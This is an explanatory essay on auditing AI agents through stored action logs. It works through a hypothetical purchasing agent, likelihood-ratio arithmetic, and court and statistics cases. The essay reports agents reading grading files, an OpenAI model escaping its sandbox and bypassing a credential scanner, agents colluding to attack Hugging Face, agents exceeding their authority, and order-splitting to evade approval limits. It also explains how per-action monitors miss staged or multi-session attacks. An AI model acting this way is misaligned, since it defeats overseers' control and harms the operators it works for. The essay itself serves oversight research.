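# Judging AI agents by their accumulated record of actions

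## What a behavioural record is and what it is used for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. An action is one step with an effect outside the model, such as running a command, making a web request, changing a file, sending a message or paying a bill. Each run of an agent produces a trajectory, which is the ordered sequence of its actions together with any reasoning the software recorded. Stored trajectories build up into a behavioural record, the history of the agent's actions across many runs. Lenders and insurers have long judged people by such histories, and companies that run agents now have the records to judge software the same way.

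A behavioural record keeps an agent's actions for later review, whereas live monitoring checks them as they happen. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early paper on how to keep track of agents, explains the difference with a messaging app, where a filter can delete a harmful message immediately even if nobody keeps the chat log. A company that likewise watches its agent without storing anything can stop a forbidden step, but it has no history to consult when a question comes up about what the agent did last month.

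Judging single outputs was a reasonable start for chatbots, because an answer usually does nothing until a person acts on it. Agents take actions themselves, and a check of the end result can miss how they got there. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) ran the Codex agent software three times on each of 77 tasks, with three language models, and recorded its behaviour at the operating-system level. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%. In one run, the agent had to find the fabricated references in a bibliography. Every lookup that its instructions prescribed failed, and it relied largely on odd-looking publication identifiers, but it still passed all nine tests.

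OpenAI wrote *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) after an internal model worked around its restrictions. It describes runs of "hours, days, or even weeks" and concludes that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough to track what the model is trying to do over a whole run.

### Ten entries from a purchasing agent's log

A hypothetical company has five branches, each with its own purchasing agent. The agent may order from approved suppliers, but a manager must approve any purchase above €5,000. The order system enforces that limit on each order separately. The agent may also update the supplier register and pay invoices that match an order. When the company as a whole buys more than €20,000 of one product, head office wants competing bids. Here is part of one branch's log, from four runs over a month.

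| No. | Run and time | Tool | Input | Result | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 3 March, 09:02 | Request inbox | Open a request from Facilities | 40 office chairs wanted | May read requests |
| 2 | A, 09:06 | Email | Ask three approved suppliers for a price | Sent | May write to suppliers |
| 3 | A, 11:30 | Email | Open the replies | Norvik cheapest, at €230 a chair | May read replies |
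| 4 | A, 11:34 | Order system | 20 chairs from Norvik, €4,600 | Order placed | Under €5,000 |
| 5 | A, 11:41 | Order system | 20 chairs from Norvik, €4,600 | Order placed | Under €5,000 |
| 6 | B, 17 March, 10:15 | Email | Open a message signed by Norvik's accounts office | Norvik has a new bank account | May read email |
| 7 | B, 10:17 | Supplier register | Replace Norvik's account number | Saved | May edit the register |
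| 8 | C, 1 April, 14:20 | Order system | 25 monitors from Telmar, €4,750 | Order placed | Under €5,000 |
| 9 | D, 2 April, 08:30 | Payments | Two Norvik invoices, €9,200 in all | Paid | Invoices match orders |
| 10 | D, 08:33 | Email | Tell Facilities that the chairs are paid for | Sent | May write to staff |

Any purchasing clerk does all of these things in an ordinary month.

### What an entry holds and what it leaves out

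The columns resemble the fields in published logging formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, requires each entry to hold the time, the agent's identity and version, the session, the type and details of the action, and the outcome. Each entry must also link to the previous one, which makes tampering detectable. Another field shows whether the software wrote the entry before or after the action, because an entry written afterwards cannot prove that anything checked beforehand whether the action was permitted. Recording the full input and output is optional, and for privacy the format stores them as hashes, short codes from which nobody can recover the text. If the log held only a hash of the message in entry 6, an investigator could confirm that a surviving copy was the email the agent read, but the hash would be of little help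 without a copy.

Other formats have no place for the last column. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for monitoring AI software, covers the agent's name and version, the conversation, the tool, the arguments passed to it and the result, but has no field for permission or for a person's approval. In *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, the software vendor TinyFish explains that the format is intended for developers looking for bugs, whereas an auditor needs to know who authorised the agent.

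In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish an action that merely appears in a log from one that an auditor can reconstruct. For example, a log may show that an agent queried a database but include neither the query nor the answer. They also prove that if a program-checkable rule depends on a field that the relevant entries never contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the log holds. Entries 4 and 5, for instance, have no request number. A human reader will guess that both orders belong to the request in entry 1, but a program that needs the number to add up the orders for each request cannot tell whether the agent kept a rule about those totals.

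Even a complete entry doesn't record why the agent acted, such as why it placed two orders for 20 chairs instead of one for 40. Written reasoning can help where it exists. Bühler and colleagues describe a trajectory as a sequence of triples, each containing a thought, an action and its result. But some model providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, so the actions are readable and the thoughts are not. The trajectory is also the agent's own account of itself, so it is good evidence only as long as the agent cooperates. It also doesn't record what happens inside the programs an agent starts. If the agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, its log may show only a single command.

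Logs can also omit context. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an auditor can see that an agent queried customer records and then sent an email. The log doesn't show that a policy check blocked the agent's first version of the email, that the agent altered the content and tried again, or that a person approved the second version. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the run was routine or the agent tried to get around the check.

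The agent's record may also lack what people told it elsewhere. The purchasing manager may have written in a chat in February that each floor pays for its own furniture, which would explain the two orders. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another internet draft and a work in progress, describes a procurement agent that manages orders over days or weeks while its permissions change. It notes that traditional logs typically hold events such as "payment executed" with no clear link to what the user wanted or who approved it. It proposes that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep records, joined by shared identifiers. This would link the manager's chat message and the bank's confirmation to the agent's ten lines about the chairs.

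### Four units of judgement

A reviewer's judgment of an agent depends on how many entries in the record they read together. The four natural units are the single action, the trajectory, the agent's whole history, and the joint activity of many agents.

Each of the ten entries passes when judged on its own. Both chair orders are under the limit, and paying an invoice that matches an order is part of the agent's job. Checking actions one at a time is enough for rules that a single action can break. Bühler and colleagues give the example of reading a private key, where a single call to the operating system shows the violation. An unapproved order for €6,000 would likewise break a rule in one action.

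Run A looks worse when read as a trajectory. Facilities asked for 40 chairs, and the agent bought them from one supplier in two orders seven minutes apart, for €9,200 in total, with no manager involved. This looks like splitting a purchase to stay under an approval limit. Reading the whole trajectory can also make an action look less suspicious. Replacing a supplier's account number (entry 7) is alarming on its own, but less so once the reader sees that the agent had just opened a notice about a new account.

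Reading the agent's whole history reverses that judgement again. Run B changed the account number and run D sent €9,200 to Norvik, presumably to the new account. Neither run contains both facts. Forging a message about new bank details is a well-known way to defraud human clerks, and nothing in the log suggests that anyone telephoned Norvik to check. The entries do not prove fraud, but they are a good reason to telephone Norvik. The history could also clear the agent of the other suspicion. If sixty earlier requests show the branch ordering furniture floor by floor with the manager's written consent, the two chair orders are routine.

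*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark for attacks spread over many sessions, includes a case designed so that the attack can't be seen in any single session. The target is an agent that manages software deployments. Over 24 sessions it receives 25 messages, four of which carry fragments of an attack that gradually establishes a false identity. A detector that reads the full log finds the attack. Because the case was constructed, it is evidence that such attacks are possible, but not of how common they are. Where one agent's history ends can also be unclear. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that investigators may have to combine logs when one agent carries on from another, for instance with the same inputs and memory.

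The order in entry 8 seems harmless by itself, but it would be a problem if the agents at the other four branches had placed the same order that afternoon. The company would then have bought 125 monitors for €23,750 without competing bids, and no single agent's history would show it. This could happen without anyone planning it, since five agents built alike might well respond to the same special offer in the same way. The 2024 paper gives two examples on a larger scale. In one, agents collude to keep prices high. In the other, vast numbers of agents move data or money at the same moment and overload a server or crash a market.

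In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that roughly 700 of them later joined the attack. Someone reading one agent's log would have seen that agent's posts and commands but very little of the operation's scale.

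Reading more lines of a record together is not always better, because the reader will also find more coincidences, and some of them will look as if the agent planned them.

### Two uses of one record

People use a behavioural record for detection, which means checking an agent's conduct for harmful patterns, and to decide how far to trust the agent next time. They might check the purchasing agent's record for harm involving the chairs and the bank account, then use it to decide whether to raise the agent's limit to €10,000 or let it negotiate contracts. When the record is used to decide on trust, it is a trust signal, meaning information that someone relies on to decide how much to let an agent do.

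*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a proposal for designing systems built around AI models, describes a single log that engineers and auditors use both to find out what went wrong and to judge which tasks they can safely delegate. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures the second use in a series of puzzle games between AI agents, where checking a partner's answer costs a coin and skipping the check risks a fatal wrong answer. Agents checked a partner with a reliable record far less than a partner with no history, though a single early failure largely prevented this reduction. They checked far more when the experimenters removed the summary of earlier games but kept the rest of the prompt the same, so the record did affect how much they checked. Whether less checking is wise depends on how well past answers predict the next one.

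A record can serve one of these purposes and fail at the other. Suppose the company keeps only a monthly summary, which shows that 211 of 214 orders arrived as requested and the other three were returned. The summary would help a manager decide whether to raise the limit for furniture, but nobody could use it to find the changed account number, because it contains no account numbers.

A security team's file has the opposite weakness if it holds only the episodes that a monitor flagged. It may contain enough to establish that the agent split an order, but it omits the ordinary purchases, so the team cannot work out what share of purchases were flagged. The team needs that share to decide whether to trust the agent, because three flagged purchases out of thirty would suggest a very different agent from three out of three thousand.

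Even the full log can be a poor basis for trusting an agent in future, however good it is for detecting what the agent has done. If the company replaces the underlying model in April, the March entries are still good evidence of what happened in March, but they are much weaker evidence of what the agent will do in May. The log is also weaker evidence when the work changes. Hundreds of uneventful furniture orders are only slight evidence of whether the agent can negotiate a lease.

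The two uses also have different deadlines. The account number changed on 17 March and the money left on 2 April, so someone looking for harmful patterns had sixteen days to spot the change and call Norvik, which could have stopped the payment. An auditor who connects the two entries in May is too late to stop it, but she can still use them to decide whether the agent should go on editing the supplier register unsupervised.

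## How acceptable actions add up to a harmful whole

The purchasing agent's two chair orders raise two separate worries. The branch spent €9,200 without a manager's approval, and the agent may have split the order deliberately, in which case it will probably evade other limits too. The two orders together caused the unapproved spending, but they are at most a sign that the agent intended to avoid approval.

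### Aggregate harm and aggregate evidence

Aggregate harm is the harm done by a set of actions when none of them is harmful alone. "Harmful" needs a threshold, because if a loss of one cent counted, hardly any action would be harmless. One workable threshold is whether the action would justify stopping the agent even if nothing else happened.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a more formal version for users who split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. The user divides a harmful aim *h* into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, which together achieve *h* although no single request does. This condition is weaker than aggregate harm, because a step can fall short of the final aim and still be harmful. In the paper's main example, an agent sends a fake email to collect passwords and only much later mails the stolen data to the attacker.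 The fake email doesn't complete the theft, but it is harmful by itself, so a check on that one action could stop the scheme, however innocent the user's requests looked.

In Derek Parfit's thousand torturers case, which Nefsky discusses in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, each torturer turns a dial by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference that a single notch makes, but a thousand notches cause excruciating pain. Parfit proposed that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Nefsky objects that this doesn't explain why an act that makes no difference belongs to the set. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, Parfit withdrew his claim that some cases require us to look at joint effects.

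That dispute is about whether each torturer acts wrongly. Someone reviewing an agent's record can stop the pain without settling it. But she still has to decide which entries to add together, which is a practical version of Nefsky's question about who belongs to the set.

Aggregate evidence consists of several weak signs that together make a hidden aim or fault likely. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) provides a clear example. One afternoon in 1963, a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past the same shop window, looking in, and returning to the corner to confer, making about a dozen trips in ten to twelve minutes. Looking into a shop window harms nobody, even a dozen times, but the detective suspected that the men were planning a robbery. He followed them, stopped them and patted them down, and he found a gun on each. The Court upheld Terry's conviction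 for carrying a concealed weapon, holding that an officer must be able to point to specific facts that, together with reasonable inferences from them, justify stepping in.

The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the agent is misbehaving than if it is not. The ratios of independent signs multiply, so five signs that are each twice as probable from a misbehaving agent have a combined ratio of 2⁵ = 32. If one agent in a thousand misbehaves, those five signs raise the probability that this agent is misbehaving to about 3%, which may justify a closer look but is far too low for a verdict. The ratios of signs with a common cause can't simply be multiplied. If Terry had been pacing while he waited for a friend, the wait would explain all of his walks, and the sixth walk would add little evidence to the first five.

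To tell harm from evidence, a reviewer can ask what would still be wrong if the agent certainly had no bad aim. If a software fault split the chair order, the suspicion disappears, but the company has still spent €9,200 without approval. If Terry was only waiting for a friend, there is nothing left to complain about. The right response also differs, since aggregate harm is a reason to stop or undo the actions, while aggregate evidence is a reason to investigate.

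### Order

Some actions are dangerous only in a particular sequence. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a paper on software that checks an agent's actions before they run, gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords, encodes the contents and sends the result to an outside address. Developers do each of these things for ordinary reasons. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the general pattern semantic privilege escalation, in which an agent makes a series of tool calls that are each permitted but whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to permit. This requires no software bug, and access controls that evaluate each call separately cannot detect it.

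OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-horizon model is the best-known report of such behaviour from real use. OpenAI designed the model to work alone on difficult, open-ended problems for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and it paused access.

In one failure, an OpenAI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when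 the sandbox blocked them. The upload was objectionable even without considering how it combined with other actions, because it broke an explicit instruction.

The other episode fits the pattern more closely. After a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential, the model found a way past the scanner and openly described its steps as a workaround. OpenAI concluded that "each step can look acceptable on its own" while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. It restored limited access after building new tests from these failures, training the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and adding a monitor that reads the whole trajectory.

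Harm by order often happens at an identifiable step, and evidence builds up before it, which helps a defender. Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until the action that achieves the final aim. In the password example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending the fake email, and at message 68 it mails out the stolen data. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that nobody yet has reason to suspect, and one at message 71 would come after the data had gone. The window is often short, with a median length of ten messages where a user splits up a request and two where the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads.

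### Volume

An action that is harmless once can also be harmful when repeated ten thousand times. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a problem that Anthropic met after it began letting its Claude models operate a computer in October 2024. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site's interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating fake clicks. Classifiers that score each interaction separately have trouble telling the two apart, because each click looks the same in both cases. Anthropic therefore added a method that summarises many interactions together.

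Strictly speaking, a single fraudulent click harms the advertiser, but a loss of a few cents is too small to act on. The case still resembles Parfit's dial because blocking one click out of ten thousand changes almost nothing. In the password theft, by contrast, blocking any one of the three steps prevents the theft.

A high volume of actions is often weaker evidence than it looks. A thorough tester may click more often than a fraudster, so the number of clicks alone does little to distinguish them. Knowing who owns the button and who pays for the clicks helps much more.

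### Spread over agents and sessions

The five branches' orders for monitors broke the €20,000 rule on competing bids only when added together. Any four of them total €19,000, so cancelling any one would have kept the company within its rule.

Nefsky discusses the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who distinguishes collective action, in which each person intends to do their part in a joint project, from "unstructured" harms such as the damage millions of drivers do to the environment. The harm from the monitor orders is unstructured, assuming the agents merely reacted to the same special offer. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were coordinating and left one another messages that an investigator could find. When the harm is unstructured, there are no such messages, so an investigator can find only the total effect of the agents' actions.

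The actions that make up a harmful whole can also be spread across different sessions of one agent, as in the benchmark attack that spanned 24 sessions. The component of Yang's software that looks for dangerous sequences keeps a separate history for each session. If an agent read the password file on Monday and sent it out in a new session on Tuesday, the component would not connect the two actions.

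### Slow drift

An agent can drift beyond what its user authorised even when no attacker is involved. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent searches a manager's mailbox for material to improve the draft. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of their runs. Overstepping was rarely necessary, since on 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without it. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks as a stress test, so these rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

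Despite the name, a single forbidden search is enough to detect this kind of drift, because Cao and colleagues fix the boundary in advance and compare every action with it. In practice, the boundary is hard to write down because part of it rests on unwritten professional norms, such as not reading a manager's mail.

Drift is harder to see when the limits on what an agent may do also change. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, describes permissions that stay in force after the conditions for them have changed. The old permission comes to cover more, even though the user has granted nothing new. One of its examples is Apple's assistant Siri, which users had allowed to respond to the words "Hey Siri". Apple faced allegations that Siri had also captured conversations in which nobody said those words, and that the data had reached advertisers.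 Apple paid $95 million to settle, without admitting liability.

*CreepScope* (2026) measures a related problem, permissions that an agent keeps after its last legitimate use for them. It replays 12 scripted workflows and, at each step, counts one unit of excess for every permission the agent holds but doesn't need for that step. Granting all of a task's permissions at the start produced an average excess of 26 units. Granting each permission only when the agent first needed it reduced the average to 13, and all of the remaining excess came from permissions that nobody had revoked. Because the workflows are scripted, these figures measure what an agent could have done rather than how agents behave. Excess permissions that an agent never uses also don't appear in a log of its actions.

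### The case for checking one action at a time

The opposing view is that actions should be checked one at a time. In *AgentTrust*, a second paper on the same software, from June, Yang (2026) argues that once agents have access to command lines and cloud accounts, people must decide whether to trust each action instead of the agent. Before an action runs, the software allows it, allows it with a warning, sends it to a person for review, or blocks it.

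The main reason for checking actions in advance is that a deleted database or a leaked password can be impossible to recover, so a reviewer who finds the problem afterwards may be too late to undo the damage. Speed makes these checks practical, and the May paper sets a target of one millisecond or less for the basic rule check on an ordinary laptop. Every block also traces back to a named rule that the agent's owner can read and dispute, whereas a judgement that a month of conduct "looks wrong" is much harder to contest. Yang also reports that the software never blocked a legitimate action outright in a replay of 45,000 actions, although these came from prepared collections and not from live use.

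OpenAI's experience gives this view some support. One incident its new monitor missed was a single command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it did anything, and OpenAI rated the incident low severity. A simple rule against that command would have caught it without any record of the model's earlier actions.

But Yang's examples count against judging an action in isolation. An engineer's agent may read a stored password to repair a failing program, and a hijacked agent may use exactly the same command to steal it. Yang concludes that no rule based only on the command can tell the two apart. He tested this by writing extra rules for cloud systems and trying them on 189 actions he had set aside. Accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not change in three categories where the danger depends mostly on intent.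 Language models acting as judges did much better, with the three strongest getting 84% to 85% right. But when two commands are identical, even a very good judge needs other information to tell them apart, such as the agent's task or its earlier steps.

*AgentTrust* is right that a check should step in before an action runs, but it is much less convincing about how many of the earlier actions the check should read. A check that sees only the current action misses harm that comes from the order of actions. One that also remembers the earlier actions can still prevent the theft by blocking the last step. Yang's software already includes this kind of memory, but only for seven preset sequences within one session. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) adds the practical objection that such guards depend on the format of each tool's commands, which differs from one agent system to another.

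Checking actions one at a time is even less effective when the harm comes from volume, because there is no particular click to block. A running count with a limit can help, but the count is already a small record of behaviour. When the harm is spread across several agents, even checking one agent's full history won't catch it, unless all the agents' actions pass through one place. Head office could have stopped the fifth monitor order if its order system had added up purchases across branches.

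Checks on single actions still work against slow drift as long as someone has written down a fixed boundary, but they fail when each new permission becomes the standard for judging the next request.

### Two hard cases

Suppose an agent reads 400 public documents in a week. The reading does no aggregate harm because it changes nothing. But if the agent combines what it read into a file with one woman's home address, daily routine and children's school, that file is dangerous even if the agent meant well, because somebody else could get hold of it. US government agencies have long made a similar argument for withholding unclassified documents that a reader could piece together into a secret. Critics reply that an agency can use this argument to withhold almost anything.

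If there is no such file, the 400 documents are at most aggregate evidence, like the walks past the shop window. Their number is poor evidence, because research agents routinely read hundreds of pages, but the choice of documents may be much better evidence. An agent that reads 400 pages about office furniture is probably looking for furniture, while an agent that reads 400 pages about one private person on the same assignment needs to explain why it did so.

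The other case is an agent that asks for slightly wider permissions each week. Suppose the purchasing agent requests a 5% increase in its €5,000 limit every week, and the manager agrees each time because 5% is very little. After a year the agent can spend about €63,000 on a single order without approval, a limit the manager would surely have refused if the agent had requested it in January. If no money has gone missing, the 52 approvals have created a risk but not yet a harm. The risk does not depend on the agent's motives, because even a well-meaning agent could make an expensive mistake or fall for a forged invoice.

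The 52 requests are weaker evidence of a hidden aim than they seem. The agent may have made them because prices rose or the branch grew. If it has a habit of asking, all the requests have one cause, and together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single request.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't require determining motive. The user sets a ceiling on the agent's authority at the start, and nothing that happens while the agent is running can raise it. Below the ceiling, the agent can lose authority at any time but can gain it only by producing evidence. With a ceiling of €10,000, the purchasing agent's first fourteen increases would bring its limit to about €9,900. The fifteenth would exceed the ceiling, so checking that request alone would be enough to refuse it.

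## When innocent actions may fairly be judged together

A fixed ceiling works because somebody decided in advance how much authority was too much. For most suspicions about an agent, nobody has set such a limit. Suppose the purchasing agent received ten requests last year for more than €5,000 of goods, and each time it placed several smaller orders, each of which it was permitted to place without a manager's approval. A reviewer has to decide whether splitting ten requests justifies a response that splitting one would not.

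### Four premises and some arithmetic

They can, if four things are true:

1. Each action is somewhat more probable from a misbehaving agent than from a well-behaved one.
2. The actions are independent given the hypothesis. For someone who already knew whether the agent was misbehaving, seeing one split request would not change the probability of the next.
3. Nobody chose these actions from a longer record because they looked bad.
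4. The reviewer has compared misbehaviour with the innocent explanations that people who know the work would offer, and not only with chance.

When these premises hold, the reviewer can multiply the likelihood ratios of the actions:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of agents that misbehave, and each *r* is the likelihood ratio of one action. For example, an agent trying to evade the limit might split 80% of large requests, while a well-behaved agent might split 40% because stock runs short or deliveries arrive in stages. Each split request then has a ratio of 2, and ten together have a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

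If only one agent in 10,000 evades the limit, this record raises the odds that an agent is evading it from 1:9,999 to 1,024:9,999, a probability of about 9%. Roughly ten out of every eleven agents with this record would be well behaved, but 9% is high enough to make it worth spending ten minutes checking the agent's instructions. A single split request would have raised the probability only from 0.01% to 0.02%, and nobody would act on that. It would take fourteen such requests to bring the probability past 50%, and twenty to reach 99%.

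Multiplying the ratios also magnifies any error in them. The company can measure the 40% from ordinary agents' logs, but the 80% is close to guesswork if it has never caught an agent evading the limit. If the true ratio is 1.5 instead of 2, ten requests have a combined ratio of only 58, and the probability of misbehaviour is about 0.6%.

### One cause behind many signs

Now suppose that one agent in ten, well behaved or not, has a standing instruction to split every large request, perhaps because each floor pays for its own furniture. A well-behaved agent without the instruction would split ten requests in a row about once in 10,000 times, so nearly every well-behaved agent with this record has the instruction. Counting agents with and without the instruction, the probability of ten splits is about 10% for a well-behaved agent and 20% for an evasive one. The combined ratio falls from 1,024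 to about 2, which was the ratio for a single split request before we added the instruction. The probability of misbehaviour falls from 9% to 0.02%.

The reviewer gets this result without knowing whether this particular agent has the instruction. The possibility is enough, because even an instruction that few agents have is far more common than ten coincidences in a row. If she finds the instruction, the ratio drops to 1, since either kind of agent would have followed it. If she looks carefully and finds none, the ratio returns to 1,024. Reading the instructions is therefore a much better use of her time than waiting for an eleventh split request.

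To see what a later action adds, the reviewer should ask how probable the tenth split request was under each hypothesis, given the previous nine. In this example, the combined ratio peaks at about 3.8 after four requests and then declines. The later splits count slightly in the agent's favour because an agent instructed to split requests would split all of them, whereas one evading the limit on its own would probably leave one or two whole.

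### Picking the evidence

The calculation also assumed that the agent had received only ten large requests. If it received 25, split ten and took the other fifteen to a manager as single orders, a file containing only the ten would be badly misleading. The agent would have split 40% of its requests, the same rate as a well-behaved agent. An evasive agent leaves 20% of requests whole and a well-behaved one leaves 60%, so each whole order has a likelihood ratio of one third. The ratio for the full record is 1,024 divided by 3¹⁵, or about 14,000 to 1 in the agent's favour.

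Selection can do the same damage even when the file is complete. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society on doctors and nurses suspected of killing patients, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) give an example in which 1,000 events fall at random over a year. The chance that a particular day has eight or more events is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day does is above 93%. A reviewer who searches a month of logs for the strangest cluster and then calculates how improbable it was is using the first kind of probability when she needs the second. She can avoid this by writing down the pattern she found and counting how often it occurs in logs she has not yet read.

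### What the American cases allow

The best-known legal source for judging innocent acts together is *Terry v. Ohio*. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that men outside a Cleveland shop had gone through a series of acts, "each of them perhaps innocent in itself", which together warranted further investigation.

The central issue in a later case was whether a court may discount such facts one at a time. In January 1998, a border patrol agent in a remote part of Arizona saw a minivan slow sharply as it approached him. The driver sat stiffly and did not look at him, and two children in the back had their knees oddly high. The children later waved at him mechanically, on and off, for four or five minutes. The van was on a rough back road that avoided a checkpoint, at the hour when the patrols changed shifts. The agent stopped it and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana.

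An appeals court held the stop unlawful because it gave several of these facts little or no weight, since each had a ready innocent explanation. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "divide-and-conquer analysis" in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002). In terms of likelihood ratios, the appeals court had rounded ratios of perhaps 1.5 or 2 down to 1, so multiplying them together could not increase the suspicion. Location also mattered. The edited opinion in *Reasonable Suspicion*, a chapter of an online law textbook from LibreTexts, explains that slowing down at the sight of an officer may be unremarkable on a busy San Francisco highway but quite unusual on an empty desert road. The same action has a higher ratio in places where innocent people seldom do it.

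The US Supreme Court repeated the rule in April 2026, in *District of Columbia v. R.W.* A police officer answered a call about a suspicious vehicle at two in the morning. Two people ran from a car as he pulled up, and the driver began to reverse with a rear door still open. A lower court had excluded the call and the passengers' flight from its analysis and found the remaining facts too weak. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that any readable opinion has to weigh the facts one by one before adding them up. The arithmetic supports both her point and the majority's. A reviewer has to estimate each fact's ratio separately and can safely drop a fact whose ratio is 1, but an innocent explanation does not by itself bring the ratio down to 1.

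"The whole picture" can be abused, because a determined observer can fit almost anything into it. In a 1989 case about a traveller whom drug agents stopped at Honolulu airport, Justice Marshall objected in dissent to their drug-courier profile, quoting a description of its "chameleon-like way of adapting to any particular set of observations". A monitor that flags an AI agent whether its reasoning is unusually long or unusually short has the same defect. Fixing the list of signs in advance helps only if some possible findings would count in the agent's favour.

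These cases all concern brief stops, and none allows a court to convict anyone on such evidence. The standard is reasonable suspicion, which the Court describes as considerably less than "more likely than not" and has declined to reduce to a neat set of rules. Terry's conviction rested on the gun in his coat, and the trial court had found that the detective lacked grounds for an arrest before he felt it. The search was also limited. When the detective patted the outside of the third man's clothes and felt no weapon, he went no further. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), as LibreTexts reprints it, the Court accepted that officers will sometimes stop innocent people, but said that if the officer learns nothing more, the person "must be allowed to go on his way".

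### Lucia de Berk

Dutch courts went much further based on a pattern and convicted an innocent woman. Lucia de Berk was a children's nurse whose colleagues had gossiped for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality. When a child in her care died suddenly, hospital officials reviewed earlier cases and classed eight more deaths and resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious. Investigators then found more suspicious deaths at other hospitals where she had worked. A court convicted her in 2003, and in 2004 an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders.

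The court consulted the law psychologist Henk Elffers as a statistician, and he compared Lucia de Berk's shifts with those of other nurses. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) reprints his data. The last column below gives the chance, under his model, of at least as many incidents in her shifts as were recorded.

| Ward | All shifts | Her shifts | All incidents | Incidents in her shifts | Chance |
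|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers assumed that every shift had the same chance of an incident, whoever was on duty, and that incidents were independent of one another. The probability that exactly *L* of *I* incidents fall in one nurse's *S* shifts, out of *N* shifts in all, is then

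C(*S*, *L*) × C(*N* − *S*, *I* − *L*) / C(*N*, *I*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Because suspicion at the children's hospital might have fallen on any of the 27 nurses on the ward, he multiplied the first figure by 27, which made it about 1 in 335,000. As *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* notes, he made no such correction for the Red Cross Hospital. He then multiplied the three results and arrived at 1 in 342 million.

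The data were unsound before he began. According to Gill and colleagues, the investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts, relabelled others without clear reasons and relied heavily on the memories of people who knew what the inquiry was looking for. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) adds that several medical experts classed certain incidents as suspicious explicitly because she had been present. Counting incidents this way will place her at most of the suspicious ones even if she did nothing.

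A few missing incidents would greatly change the probability. The data showed no incidents in the 887 shifts at the children's hospital without de Berk. Gill and colleagues calculated the effect of witnesses having forgotten some. One forgotten incident changes the probability from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1.1 million, four change it to 1 in 30,000, and eight, an error in fewer than 1% of those shifts, change it to about 1 in 1,900. Elffers had also assumed that the ward had seen an unusual number of incidents. It had seen even more two years earlier, but the hospital director had not told the investigators because the ward then had a different name.

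Multiplying the three results was also a mistake, because Elffers's figures were p-values, not likelihood ratios. A p-value here is the probability of seeing at least this many incidents if only chance was at work. A nurse with average results has a p-value of around one half on each ward. After ten wards, the product would be about 1 in 1,000, and she would look guilty merely for having worked in ten places. Each of her likelihood ratios would be 1 or less, because an average result is at least as probable from an innocent nurse as from a murderer, so multiplying them would not make her look guilty.

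Gill and colleagues then dropped the assumption that all nurses are alike. When they pooled the three wards and kept that assumption, the probability that a nurse would have 14 or more of the 27 incidents in her shifts was about 1 in 3.8 million. They next let each nurse have her own rate of incidents, drawn from an exponential distribution. An average nurse would see 3.13 incidents in de Berk's 201 shifts, and the probability of 14 or more becomes

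(3.13 / 4.13)¹⁴ ≈ 0.02, or about 1 in 49

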